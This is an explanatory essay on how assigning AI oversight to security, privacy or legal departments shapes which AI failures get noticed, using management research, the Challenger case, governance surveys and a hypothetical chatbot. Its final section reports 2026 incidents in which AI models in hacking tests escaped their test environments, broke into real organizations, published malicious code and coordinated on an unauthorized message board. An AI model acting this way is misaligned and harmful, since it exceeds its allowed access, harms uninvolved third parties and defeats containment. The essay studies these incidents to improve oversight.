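# How organizational silos shape which AI failures get noticed

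## Why departments may see some risks and not others

An organizational silo is a department whose people, methods and reporting lines are largely separate from those of other departments. Large organizations divide their work this way because specialists do it better and faster. A well-known drawback is that a problem can arise between two departments when neither is responsible for it, or reach a department whose staff do not recognize it.

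An organization that builds or buys AI systems has to decide who checks them. Many give the job to a department that already exists for another purpose, usually security, privacy, legal or compliance. That department becomes the oversight function, with primary responsibility for reviewing the organization's AI systems. Its managers set its remit, the risks it is supposed to look for. The department will probably bring some of its existing questionnaires, vocabulary and ideas about what a serious incident looks like. Does the choice of department then steer attention toward the risks its profession knows and away from others?

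AI is a hard case for an organization divided into departments because its failure modes, the ways a system can go wrong or cause harm, differ so much. A chatbot can leak a customer's address. An attacker can trick it into revealing a password. It can also encourage someone in a ruinous plan through sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The last case may involve no attacker, misplaced personal data or broken law, so it is not obvious which of the usual departments would stop it.

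### What each profession learns to look for

Security staff learn to think about an adversary. They protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and they write threat models, which set out who might attack a system, why and how. Privacy staff track what personal data the organization collects, for what purpose and on what legal ground, who sees it and how long it is kept. Their standard tool is the impact assessment, a structured questionnaire that a team completes before it uses a system. European data protection law requires one where the handling of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Lawyers and compliance officers start from rules and liability, and ask which statute, contract or regulator applies and what the organization would have to prove in a dispute. Safety staff, whose discipline grew up around things like aircraft and chemical plants,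 carry out hazard analysis, a study of how a system can cause harm in use, whether or not anyone intends it or attacks the system. NASA, for instance, graded each of the space shuttle's 60,000 component parts by the consequences of its failure, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004).

These descriptions are about training, and many people know more than one of the four fields. Writers on AI also disagree about where "safety" ends and "security" begins. But the fields' habits differ enough that four competent reviewers could read the same description of a chatbot and each list different risks.

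A narrow view can also be useful. *Executives Perceptual Filters* (1988), by the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, points out that a person who perceived everything without distortion could not use a telephone beside a noisy street. Specialists have good filters for their specialty, but the same filters can leave odd gaps. When the paper was written, two amateur astronomers had found a great majority of the known comets, presumably because professionals thought their time better spent on other things. The paper also cites an argument that business managers overlook saboteurs and terrorists because they find it "unthinkable" that anyone would attack their firm. One function of a security department is to correct that oversight, but expecting it to correct all the others would cause trouble.

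### The 1958 experiment and its replications

Experimental research on this starts with *Selective Perception* (1958), a very short paper by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon. The participants were 23 executives from one large manufacturing company who were attending a company training program. Each read a business case of about 10,000 words on the Castengo Steel Company, which made seamless steel tubes. The case contained many facts but little evaluation, so the executives had to work out for themselves what was wrong. Before the class discussed it, each wrote down Castengo's most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first. In earlier sessions, the instructor had reminded them to think as the head of the whole firm would.

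Dearborn and Simon then sorted the answers by department.

| Department | Executives | Named sales | Named "clarify organization" | Named human relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 23 | 10 | 8 | 3 |

In Dearborn and Simon's study, five of the six sales executives named sales as the company's main problem, compared with five of the other 17 executives. Four of the five production executives wanted the organization clarified, compared with four of the other 18. The three who named human relations worked in public relations, industrial relations and the medical department. Three accountants also named sales, but their jobs all involved analyzing the profitability of products. Dearborn and Simon interpreted the pattern as selective perception, the tendency to notice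 what one's training and job make familiar. They thought it persisted even when the executives were explicitly told to take the company's point of view.

The result is neat, but it comes from only 23 executives, who all worked for one employer and read the same case. If the ten answers naming sales had been spread at random among them, five or more would have come from the six sales executives about 3.5 percent of the time. If one of the five sales executives who named sales had answered differently, the figure would be about 13 percent. People who find selling interesting may also choose sales careers, in which case the department did not create the outlook. The question also asked for only one problem, and a production manager who named organization may have considered sales a close second, so the counts measure what executives ranked highest and don't show whether they failed to see other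 problems.

Thirty years later the result looked weaker. In *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988), James Walsh measured managers' entire work histories instead of just their current department. He also measured their belief structures, roughly the categories they use to sort business problems, and took three measures of how they handled information in a loosely defined decision. He did not find the "simple-minded information processors" that earlier writers had led people to expect. Waller, Huber and Glick went further in a field study, *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (1995). They found that experience in a functional area had no effect on which changes top executives perceived in their organizations' environments.

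To find out why the results disagreed, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, systematically replicated both the 1958 study and Walsh's. They concluded that the two studies had reached different answers largely because they had used different procedures. Managers perceived more broadly when the researchers encouraged them to identify more problems. Contrary to Walsh's theory, belief structures did not explain the link between experience and perception. Where experience in an area was related to what managers perceived, the relationship was mostly negative. Beyer and colleagues took this as a sign that experience may produce "selective imperception", meaning that a career in one function can teach people to overlook some things as well as to notice others.

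Background can narrow what people report, and the wording of a question can widen it again, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that people see only their own department's problems. If the same is true for AI, the wording of a review form would matter as well as the profession of the person filling it in. This is an analogy, though, because the people studied were business managers thinking about companies, and none of them was reviewing a technology for harm.

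### Structural secrecy, attention and jurisdiction

These experiments also test people one at a time, so they leave out the reporting lines, budgets and rivals found in a department. The best evidence on how those factors matter comes from sociology and from a much-studied accident.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA had been finding O-ring damage after flights for years. Vaughan began studying the disaster as a case of organizational misconduct. She dropped that hypothesis in the thirteenth month, after discovering that actions the official investigators had called rule violations complied with NASA's rules. She went on to use more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators,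 and her own interviews.

Part of Vaughan's explanation is structural secrecy, which *System Effects* defines as the way organization structure and dependence on others for information "obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, and nobody had to hide anything for its seriousness to go uncommunicated. Before each launch, the engineers' risk assessments passed up through a four-tier review. At the lowest tier, Vaughan found thick packages of charts and arguments that lasted all day. By the top tier, these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data was no longer there. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently. Both heard about a problem only if the engineers had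 already defined it as serious.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers and engineers had agreed for years before the last launch, although she had expected the managers, who were responsible for cost and schedule, to have disagreed with the engineers, who were responsible for safety. A NASA manager told her, "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike." They held different positions in the organization, but their shared profession gave them a common view of what was acceptable. Similarly, two departments reviewing the same AI system may add little to each other's reviews if they hire from the same schools, while a single department with staff from varied backgrounds might notice a good deal.

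Reorganizing did not fix NASA's safety problems. The presidential commission that investigated Challenger called for an independent safety office with direct authority over all safety bodies in the agency. Vaughan writes that NASA created a headquarters office, but each space center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director and got its funding from the activities it oversaw. Seventeen years after Challenger, the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to another known defect, foam that broke loose during launch.

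William Ocasio's attention-based view of the firm, published in 1997, holds that what a firm does depends on which issues its decision-makers attend to. Those issues depend on the situation the decision-makers are in, such as a meeting with a particular agenda. The firm's rules, resources and social relationships determine who ends up in which situation and what information they have. On this view, a company can miss a problem even when everyone in it is alert, because no channel brings the problem to anyone able to act.

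An older example comes from Starbuck and Milliken. Top managers at Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators, told the sales staff to interview Facit's customers to find out how much of a threat electronic calculators posed. The customers almost unanimously preferred mechanical machines, and the sales staff kept reporting this accurately while the number of customers plummeted. People who had switched to electronic calculators were no longer customers, so nobody interviewed them.

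Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) adds a motive, which is that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognized right to define a kind of problem and treat it. Each profession bases its claim on its own ways of diagnosing the problem, reasoning about it and treating it. One of Abbott's examples is ordinary personal unhappiness in the United States, which people took to the clergy in the nineteenth century. Neurologists then recast much of it as a disorder of the nerves, and psychiatrists later took it over and described it in psychological terms. The unhappiness may have been much the same throughout, but its name, its treatment and the profession paid to treat it all changed.

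If Abbott is right, a department that takes on AI oversight has reasons to describe AI's risks in terms its own methods can handle, because it may gain budget and standing by doing so. This differs from selective perception, because a professional can understand a rival's account of a problem and still contest it.

### Five explanations for an unaddressed harm

All of this makes it tempting to blame a silo whenever an organization fails to stop a harm. There are at least five explanations, and each case in the sections that follow has to face all of them:

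1. Nobody saw the problem.
2. Someone saw it, but it lay outside that person's or team's remit.
3. Someone saw it and objected, and a person with more authority overruled them.
4. Someone saw it, but acting on it was costly.
5. Nobody could measure it.

Only the first two directly support the silo explanation, and the first does so only if there is some sign that people with different training would have caught the problem, or did catch it elsewhere. If the problem was new to every profession, putting a different department in charge would not have helped. The other three can still involve silos indirectly, but that needs separate evidence. A warning may be overruled because it comes from a team with little standing, and a measure may be missing because no department thought it was its job to build one.

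The five explanations can overlap, and the Challenger accident fits nearly all of them. A clear example of the second comes from the morning of the launch, when a crew sent to inspect the ice on the shuttle and the pad noticed very low temperatures on the booster rockets. Starbuck and Milliken write that the crew did not report the temperatures because the observation was not relevant to their assignment.

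The best-known account of the accident belongs under the third. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Managers there, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The engineers had told those managers about the danger, so no silo hid it from them that night. Vaughan does not deny that the argument took place, but she objects to projecting it onto the earlier years, when the same engineers judged O-ring damage acceptable in their risk assessments for flight after flight.

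Cost also played a part. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints. When parachutes failed, the reusable boosters sank, which was expensive, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences". NASA did halt flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But Vaughan writes that it lacked the time and resources for a thorough hazard analysis of ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. The presidential commission also found that neither NASA nor its contractor understood why the O-ring damage kept happening. They had done too little testing and had not carefully analyzed the flight history, so on the eve of the launch they lacked the data to judge the risk properly.

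The first explanation fits least well, since the O-ring damage was common knowledge. It applies, at most, to the safety staff, who knew that the O-rings eroded but did not learn how much the erosion mattered. Such partial knowledge may well occur in AI cases too, where a department can have a problem on file under a heading that makes it look minor.

Telling these explanations apart requires records made before the harm, such as a dated warning, the text of a remit, the questions on a review form, or a note of who made a decision and why. Recollections gathered afterward are weaker evidence, because people who know that something ended badly reason backward. Starbuck and Milliken describe how observers infer a wrong action from the bad result, then a flawed analysis from the wrong action, and finally that somebody failed to perceive what was there. They add that many of the same actions had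 preceded earlier shuttle flights, and that no participant had called them mistakes after those flights. The presidential commission had trouble with this too. Vaughan found that fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, and that the commission took testimony from the seven who had opposed launching but from none of those in favor.

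## Companies that give AI oversight to privacy, legal and security departments

At roughly half of companies, a department that already handled security, privacy, law, risk or compliance has the main responsibility for AI oversight. Two surveys support that estimate, although they differ on which department most often has this role.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports on the consulting firm's survey of about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. The breakdown by department appears in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the other survey, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) questioned more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring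 2024. The results are in the IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), written with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

| McKinsey survey: who has primary responsibility | Share | IAPP survey: who has primary responsibility | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security (cyber, fraud and privacy) | 21% | Privacy | 22% |
| Risk and compliance | 19% | Legal and compliance | 22% |
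| Dedicated AI governance roles | 17% | IT | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 13% | Data governance | 10% |
| Engineering | 8% | Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Legal | 6% | Security | 5% |
| Internal audit and ethics | 5% | Risk management | 4% |
| No department | 5% | Executive leadership | 4% |

The IAPP is the privacy profession's association, so its survey probably reaches more companies in which privacy staff are prominent. McKinsey counts privacy as part of information security, while the IAPP lists the two separately, so a company whose privacy officer runs AI governance would appear under "information security" in McKinsey's survey and "privacy" in the IAPP's. The IAPP's list has no category for dedicated AI governance roles, so an AI governance lead in the legal department probably counts as legal. The surveys were also more than a year and a half apart.

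Much of the disagreement between the two surveys disappears when similar departments are grouped. Security and privacy departments lead AI oversight at 21 percent of organizations in McKinsey's survey and 27 percent in the IAPP's. Legal, compliance, risk, audit and ethics departments lead it at 30 percent in McKinsey's and about 32 percent in the IAPP's. Together, the two groups lead at 51 percent of organizations in McKinsey's survey and about 59 percent in the IAPP's. Customer care, which hears from users when a product goes wrong, leads at 1 percent of organizations in McKinsey's survey.

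Between the last two rounds of McKinsey's survey, the share of organizations with a dedicated AI governance role in charge of AI oversight rose from 14 to 17 percent, while the share led by older risk and compliance departments rose from 13 to 19 percent. The share led by data and analytics departments fell, and the share with nobody in charge fell from 9 to 5 percent.

A ranking of lead departments identifies who has primary responsibility for AI oversight, but other people may also take part. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed executives at 1,000 large companies in early 2024, and 52 percent reported having a responsible AI team drawn from several disciplines. In the IAPP's survey, 39 percent of organizations had an AI governance committee.

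### AI duties in privacy job advertisements

Job advertisements offer evidence of the same arrangement that does not rely on survey answers. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analyzed 1,143 American postings for privacy jobs, collected from LinkedIn and Indeed in the summer of 2025. Of these postings, 51 percent mentioned AI, but only 68, about 6 percent, had "AI" in the job title. Some of these titles were familiar ones with AI added, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Employers asked for the best-known privacy certificate 373 times and for the IAPP's certificate in AI governance 16 times. Most of these employers seem to have wanted a privacy specialist who could also take on some AI work.

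The researchers acknowledge that because they searched for privacy jobs, they could not count AI governance jobs that employers advertised separately. They also had no comparison group from other professions, and by 2025 all kinds of office job advertisements may have commonly mentioned AI.

The postings are also some evidence that a privacy department need not have a narrow outlook. Employers asked for degrees in computer science and related engineering fields 227 times, law and policy 119 times, and psychology, sociology or social work 55 times. On paper, a privacy office with a lawyer, a programmer and a former social worker is less uniform than NASA's managers and engineers were. But job postings describe whom employers hoped to hire, and the people they hired may have been more alike.

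### The risks companies call relevant and the risks they act on

If the choice of department affects which risks get attention, companies are likely to do more about the risks that security, privacy and legal staff know best. McKinsey asked respondents which AI risks were relevant to their organization and which ones it was actively mitigating. Stanford HAI published both sets of figures. Dividing the share mitigating a risk by the share that considered it relevant gives a rough rate of follow-through.

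| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated as a share of relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |

The last column is exact only if every organization that mitigated a risk also called it relevant. This seems likely, but the published figures do not confirm it.

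The silo explanation predicts part of this pattern. Follow-through is 81 to 85 percent for cybersecurity, compliance and privacy, which each have an established profession. It is 64 to 73 percent for fairness, unintended actions and explainability, which have no dedicated department in most companies. If the roughly 500 respondents were a random sample, chance could plausibly explain the difference between privacy and fairness, but could hardly explain the one between cybersecurity and unintended actions.

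Inaccuracy is an exception, because it isn't the specialty of security, privacy or legal staff, yet it tops both lists and has the highest follow-through by a wide margin. In the previous round, 60 percent of respondents called inaccuracy relevant and 55 percent were mitigating it. Mitigation rose by 16 points over the next year, while no department's share of primary responsibility moved by more than six points. Something other than a change of department must explain most of the increase, and the obvious candidate is that users notice wrong answers and complain about them.

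Measurement may explain some of the rest. Stanford HAI says that testing methods for factuality are maturing, but that fairness is one of the hardest qualities to measure, because a metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. A company that can measure wrong answers but not unfair ones will find it easier to work on accuracy, whoever is in charge. Unintended actions were also new to this round of the survey. They matter most for AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and many companies had only begun to use agents.

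Having many specialists in a field also doesn't guarantee that companies will act on its risks. McKinsey singles out privacy and intellectual property as areas where mitigation lags well behind awareness, by 10 and 11 percentage points. These gaps are smaller than the 15 points for unintended actions, but large for subjects with so many specialists.

Reuel and colleagues found a different order in early 2024. Executives selected privacy and data governance most often, at 51 percent, followed by cybersecurity at 47 percent and reliability, the nearest equivalent to inaccuracy, at 45 percent. Twenty-nine percent selected fairness, almost the same share as in McKinsey's later survey. The surveys used different categories and samples, so the change in the top risks may mean little. But fairness was low in both, so its position is less likely to result from the design of one questionnaire.

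The main weakness of all these figures is that nobody has published them by lead department. Testing the silo explanation would require comparing companies where security leads with companies where legal leads, to see whether they act on different risks. McKinsey connects the lead department only to a "maturity" score, from one to four, for how well developed a company's responsible AI practices are. A company could score high with thorough procedures for the wrong risks. Companies that gave the job to AI governance specialists or to internal audit and ethics teams averaged 2.6, and companies with nobody clearly in charge averaged 1.8.

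A survey can also measure only the risks it lists. McKinsey's listed 15, and none was flattery, emotional dependence or bad personal advice. Stanford HAI describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which researchers identified harms including manipulation within the relationship and encouragement of self-harm. According to Stanford HAI, most AI safety frameworks don't cover harms that arise from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, which would mean that nearly everyone's training omits them. The survey may also overstate how well companies notice the risks it did list, since Beyer and colleagues found that managers perceived more broadly when researchers prompted them to.

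### How a privacy assessment becomes an AI assessment

Privacy offices usually adapt the forms they already have. The IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* cites an earlier survey in which more than half of the respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy program, and more than 40 percent used existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk.

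IBM, for example, gave its Chief Privacy Office the task of making sure the company developed and used AI responsibly. That office already ran a system for tracking privacy impact assessments and compliance with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it extended the system to cover AI. IBM later renamed it the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. According to the IAPP, whose account relies on the company, the existing privacy tools made the transition smooth.

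Under the GDPR, an impact assessment must describe what the organization will do with personal data and why, judge whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out measures to address those risks. A privacy office can add questions about AI to this assessment, such as which model the product uses, what data went into training it, and whether a person can correct its output.

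The procedure around the form matters as much as the questions. At the payments company Mastercard, whose AI governance program grew out of its privacy and data strategy teams, a core team screens proposed AI projects, concentrating on those that use personal information or could affect people, society or the company's reputation. The team calls in other specialists, such as an intellectual property lawyer, depending on the risks it identifies. Projects that might be high risk go to a council of senior leaders co-chaired by the chief privacy officer. The consulting firm BCG starts earlier, making a first estimate of the risks before a project begins. Specialists in engineering, security, data protection, law and compliance then add their findings to a shared tool.

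Calling in experts when they are needed is sensible, but a fault that the first reviewers do not recognize will not reach the specialist who would have understood it. The first question on a screening form can have a similar effect. If it asks whether a product handles personal data, a team that answers "no" may skip most of what follows, including any AI questions further down. Mastercard's screening avoids this by also asking about effects on people and society.

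Privacy law is broader than its name suggests. The GDPR refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms", and its preamble lists discrimination among the harms that handling personal data can cause. This wording gives privacy reviewers good grounds to ask whether a system treats some people worse than others, but it is harder to establish whether they do so in practice.

Yener and colleagues summarize several interview studies of this work. Kilhoffer, Wilder and Bashir found in 2024 that privacy engineers act as go-betweens for legal and engineering teams and teach both. Samarin and colleagues found in 2025 that privacy reviews were central to the job and that much of the job was translating between lawyers and technical staff. Reviewers in that position learn about a product largely from the people building it, much as NASA's safety staff learned about the O-rings from the agency's engineers.

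### When the form stands in for the protection

A department can also recognize a problem and handle it in a way that changes nothing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in employment law in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992). American civil rights laws banned discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do to comply, and employers responded with measures that outsiders could see, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these measures changed how firms treated their workers, but others did little.

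In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues later examined 1,024 federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law regulates help decide what counts as obeying it.

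The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied the idea to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), using interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell privacy software. Waldman argues that impact assessments, audits and paper trails can become symbols of compliance that replace real protection.

In interviews for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found a more favorable picture, in which corporate privacy officers had become influential and helped turn legal requirements into company practice. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed the technologists who build products and found that privacy hardly figured in their design work. Both accounts may be accurate, since a privacy officer can set a firm policy that has little effect on an engineer working to a deadline.

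Edelman and Waldman describe reviews that a team can pass with paperwork alone, which is a different problem from selective perception. Suppose an AI assessment includes the question "Has the team considered bias?" The team ticks "yes" and attaches a paragraph. Even a reviewer who knows a great deal about bias would have no basis for sending the form back, because the team only has to say it considered bias, not provide a test result. Moving the form to a different department would not help much, and a new AI safety department could come to accept the same kind of answer. Neither scholar's research measured AI assessments, so how often this happens with them is unknown.

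### An invented example: a chatbot that fails in one dialect

Suppose a county buys a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. Its answers are correct 90 percent of the time when residents write in the standard language but only 70 percent of the time when they write in a regional dialect, so dialect speakers get wrong answers three times as often. Some are wrongly told that they don't qualify for housing support and never apply. Security and privacy departments might miss this problem because nobody has attacked the chatbot and it doesn't ask for names.

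The county and the chatbot are invented, but real models have had larger drops. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning when the questions were in a regional dialect.

Three departments review the chatbot before launch.

| Review | What the reviewer would probably ask | Would this catch the fault? |
|---|---|---|
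| Privacy | What personal data will residents type in? On what legal ground does the county use it? Who can read the conversations, and how long does the county keep them? Could the system harm people's rights and freedoms? | Possibly, if the reviewer takes the last question to include unequal service |
| Security | Could an attacker extract other residents' data or plant hidden instructions? Who can change the system? How would staff detect a breach? | Probably not |
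| Legal | Is the county liable for wrong advice? What must the supplier guarantee? Do equality laws apply, and does any protected group get worse service? | Perhaps, if someone has test results for dialect speakers |

The security reviewer might test the chatbot in the dialect, since testers sometimes switch to a less common language or dialect to see whether filters still work. But the reviewer would be looking for answers the filters should have blocked, and would not count a polite, wrong answer about housing support as a finding.

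The legal reviewer is the most likely to ask whether the system disadvantages speakers of a dialect, because equality law in many countries covers practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage even unintentionally. Dialect is seldom a protected characteristic itself, but it often goes together with ethnicity or national origin. The reviewer would then need figures for each dialect, but the supplier has probably tested only the standard language, so "no known disparity" would be an honest answer on the form.

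The county might also have an overall accuracy figure, which would hide the problem. If 5 percent of the questions are in dialect, the chatbot answers 89 percent of all questions correctly instead of 90. A manager who tracks accuracy every month would see nothing unusual.

The wrong answers are both an accuracy problem and a fairness problem. They could get prompt attention if the county classifies them as inaccuracy, but very little if it classifies them as unfairness. In McKinsey's survey, 71 percent of organizations were mitigating the risk of inaccuracy, while only 22 percent were mitigating fairness risks.

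The privacy review could even make the fault harder to find after launch. A careful reviewer might recommend that the county delete conversations quickly and record nothing about users' backgrounds. This would protect residents but remove the data needed to compare dialect speakers with everyone else. Stanford HAI notes a related conflict within the models themselves, citing recent studies in which gains in privacy reduced fairness.

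Suppose all three departments approve the chatbot. The county's records might show whether a silo caused the harm. A silo is a good explanation if no review form mentioned unequal performance and a benefits adviser who talks to dialect speakers every week could have predicted the trouble. If the legal reviewer asked for a dialect test and the county refused to pay for it, the problem was cost or authority. If no usable test existed, the problem was measurement.

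### What existing departments do well

Companies have good reasons to use an existing department. It often has the standing to delay a launch, it has staff, and employees know how to send it a project. A new team has to acquire all of that while the company keeps releasing products. In McKinsey's survey, companies with nobody clearly in charge had the lowest maturity scores, so an imperfect choice of department is probably better than none.

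Existing departments can also spot a new problem early. In 2018, the legal and data protection department at Randstad, an international staffing company, was the first to notice that more advanced analytics and machine learning might have legal consequences. It brought in the IT department, and together they wrote a first set of AI principles in 2019. Legal training was useful there because automated employment decisions can easily break the law.

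Other considerations can decide which department oversees AI. At Randstad, responsibility later moved gradually from IT toward privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left. The IAPP suspects that executives often give AI governance to whichever department under their control is most convenient. This is close to what Abbott's account of professional competition would predict, and it means that a department's lead role is weak evidence that anyone judged it the best at finding AI's faults.

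The staffing advantage can also be smaller than it looks. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that more than 80 percent of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond their existing privacy jobs. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, reported that privacy teams were shrinking, and half of its respondents expected a smaller privacy budget within 12 months. In the IAPP's AI survey, 64 percent of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient. Reviewers short of time will probably rely more on the questions they already know how to answer.

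The most direct evidence in favor of privacy departments is an IAPP survey that asked respondents how confident they were that their organization could comply with the EU AI Act. Where privacy led AI governance, 67 percent were somewhat or totally confident, compared with 52 percent of all respondents. The figure was 74 percent where ethics and compliance led and 36 percent where IT did. The IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics departments are probably the better choice to lead.

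Respondents' confidence may not match their performance. The AI Act had not yet entered into force in spring 2024, so they were predicting how they would do under a law that nobody had applied to them. Privacy and compliance staff may be more confident because complying with European law is their job, but that confidence is little guide to how they would handle faults that no law addresses. Company size could also contribute, since larger companies tended to be more confident and organizations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample.

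Reuel and colleagues came closer to measuring what companies do. They gave each company one score for its policies and processes and another for the safeguards it had fully put into operation for the risks it had identified. Nine percent of companies reached the top level for policies and processes, 0.8 percent reached it for safeguards, and none reached it for both. The scores are based on executives' own answers, and the researchers warn that such surveys tend to draw favorable responses.

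## One set of incidents read as a security fault and as a safety failure

In 2026, while several AI companies were testing how well their models could hack, the models entered the systems of real organizations that had nothing to do with the tests. The companies had to explain these very similar incidents in public within a few weeks of each other. Surveys show which department a company has put in charge of AI, but these explanations come closer to showing how two professions would explain the same failure.

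Most of the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, had built the exercises around fictional targets. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access.

### Who noticed

OpenAI's case came out first and was the least like the others. On July 21 the company disclosed that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realize this until Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. The hack lasted several days, and the models coordinated it on an unauthorized message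 board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic then reviewed its own records of 141,006 test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems had installed it. An internal research model had broken into a third company's application before stopping. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among records that its first search had missed.

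According to OpenAI (2026), Anthropic told Irregular about a case on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar one two days later. Meta disclosed another on August 5. Google's case became public only on September 18, although its Gemini model had entered three organizations' systems in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

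The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, three days into its own hacking test, which deliberately gave the models live internet access, its security team saw unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. The institute contained the activity within about an hour. It found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to the passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and an OpenAI model took two. The security team had found a problem with the models' behavior through the ordinary practice of monitoring what leaves the network.

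### The first explanations

Meta's spokesperson told CNN that the company's case was caused by "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Irregular stressed that the incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI filed its account of the Irregular and AISI cases under "Security" and wrote mostly about test environments. Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.

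Three responses don't fit the silo explanation, which would lead us to expect security staff to blame the test setup and safety staff to blame the model. Google's statement came from Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, who mentioned Irregular's changes to its testing but drew a lesson about "training powerful AI models to act responsibly". Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, calls what the AISI found "genie behavior", which describes the model rather than the network. Anthropic, which employs many researchers on model behavior, initially pointed to operations.

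The first statements may also have a simpler explanation. A company might rather report that a contractor left a connection open than that its product attacked strangers, and that motive could produce the same wording whichever department wrote it. Anthropic explains its own early account differently, saying that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had done only a preliminary analysis.

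### Treating it as a containment problem

Many security specialists found the incidents familiar. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called OpenAI's breakout "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure. The experts Simmons (2026) consulted for *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* wanted better operational controls. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software vulnerabilities, was surprised that the developers had taken so long to detect the activity and had not been watching in real time.

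Anthropic has since adopted much of this advice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says outside testers should now run hacking tests without internet access by default, verify the isolation before every test, and have a monitor that can end a run. They should also tell the model what is off limits, using an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"), and confirm that each challenge can be solved, because a model given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. The last two precautions depend on knowing how models behave, and an engineer working from a standard checklist for isolating a network might not think of them.

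The best argument for starting with containment is that, as Anthropic believes, none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Engineers can also check a network connection before a test, but nobody can yet verify that a model will behave well in every situation.

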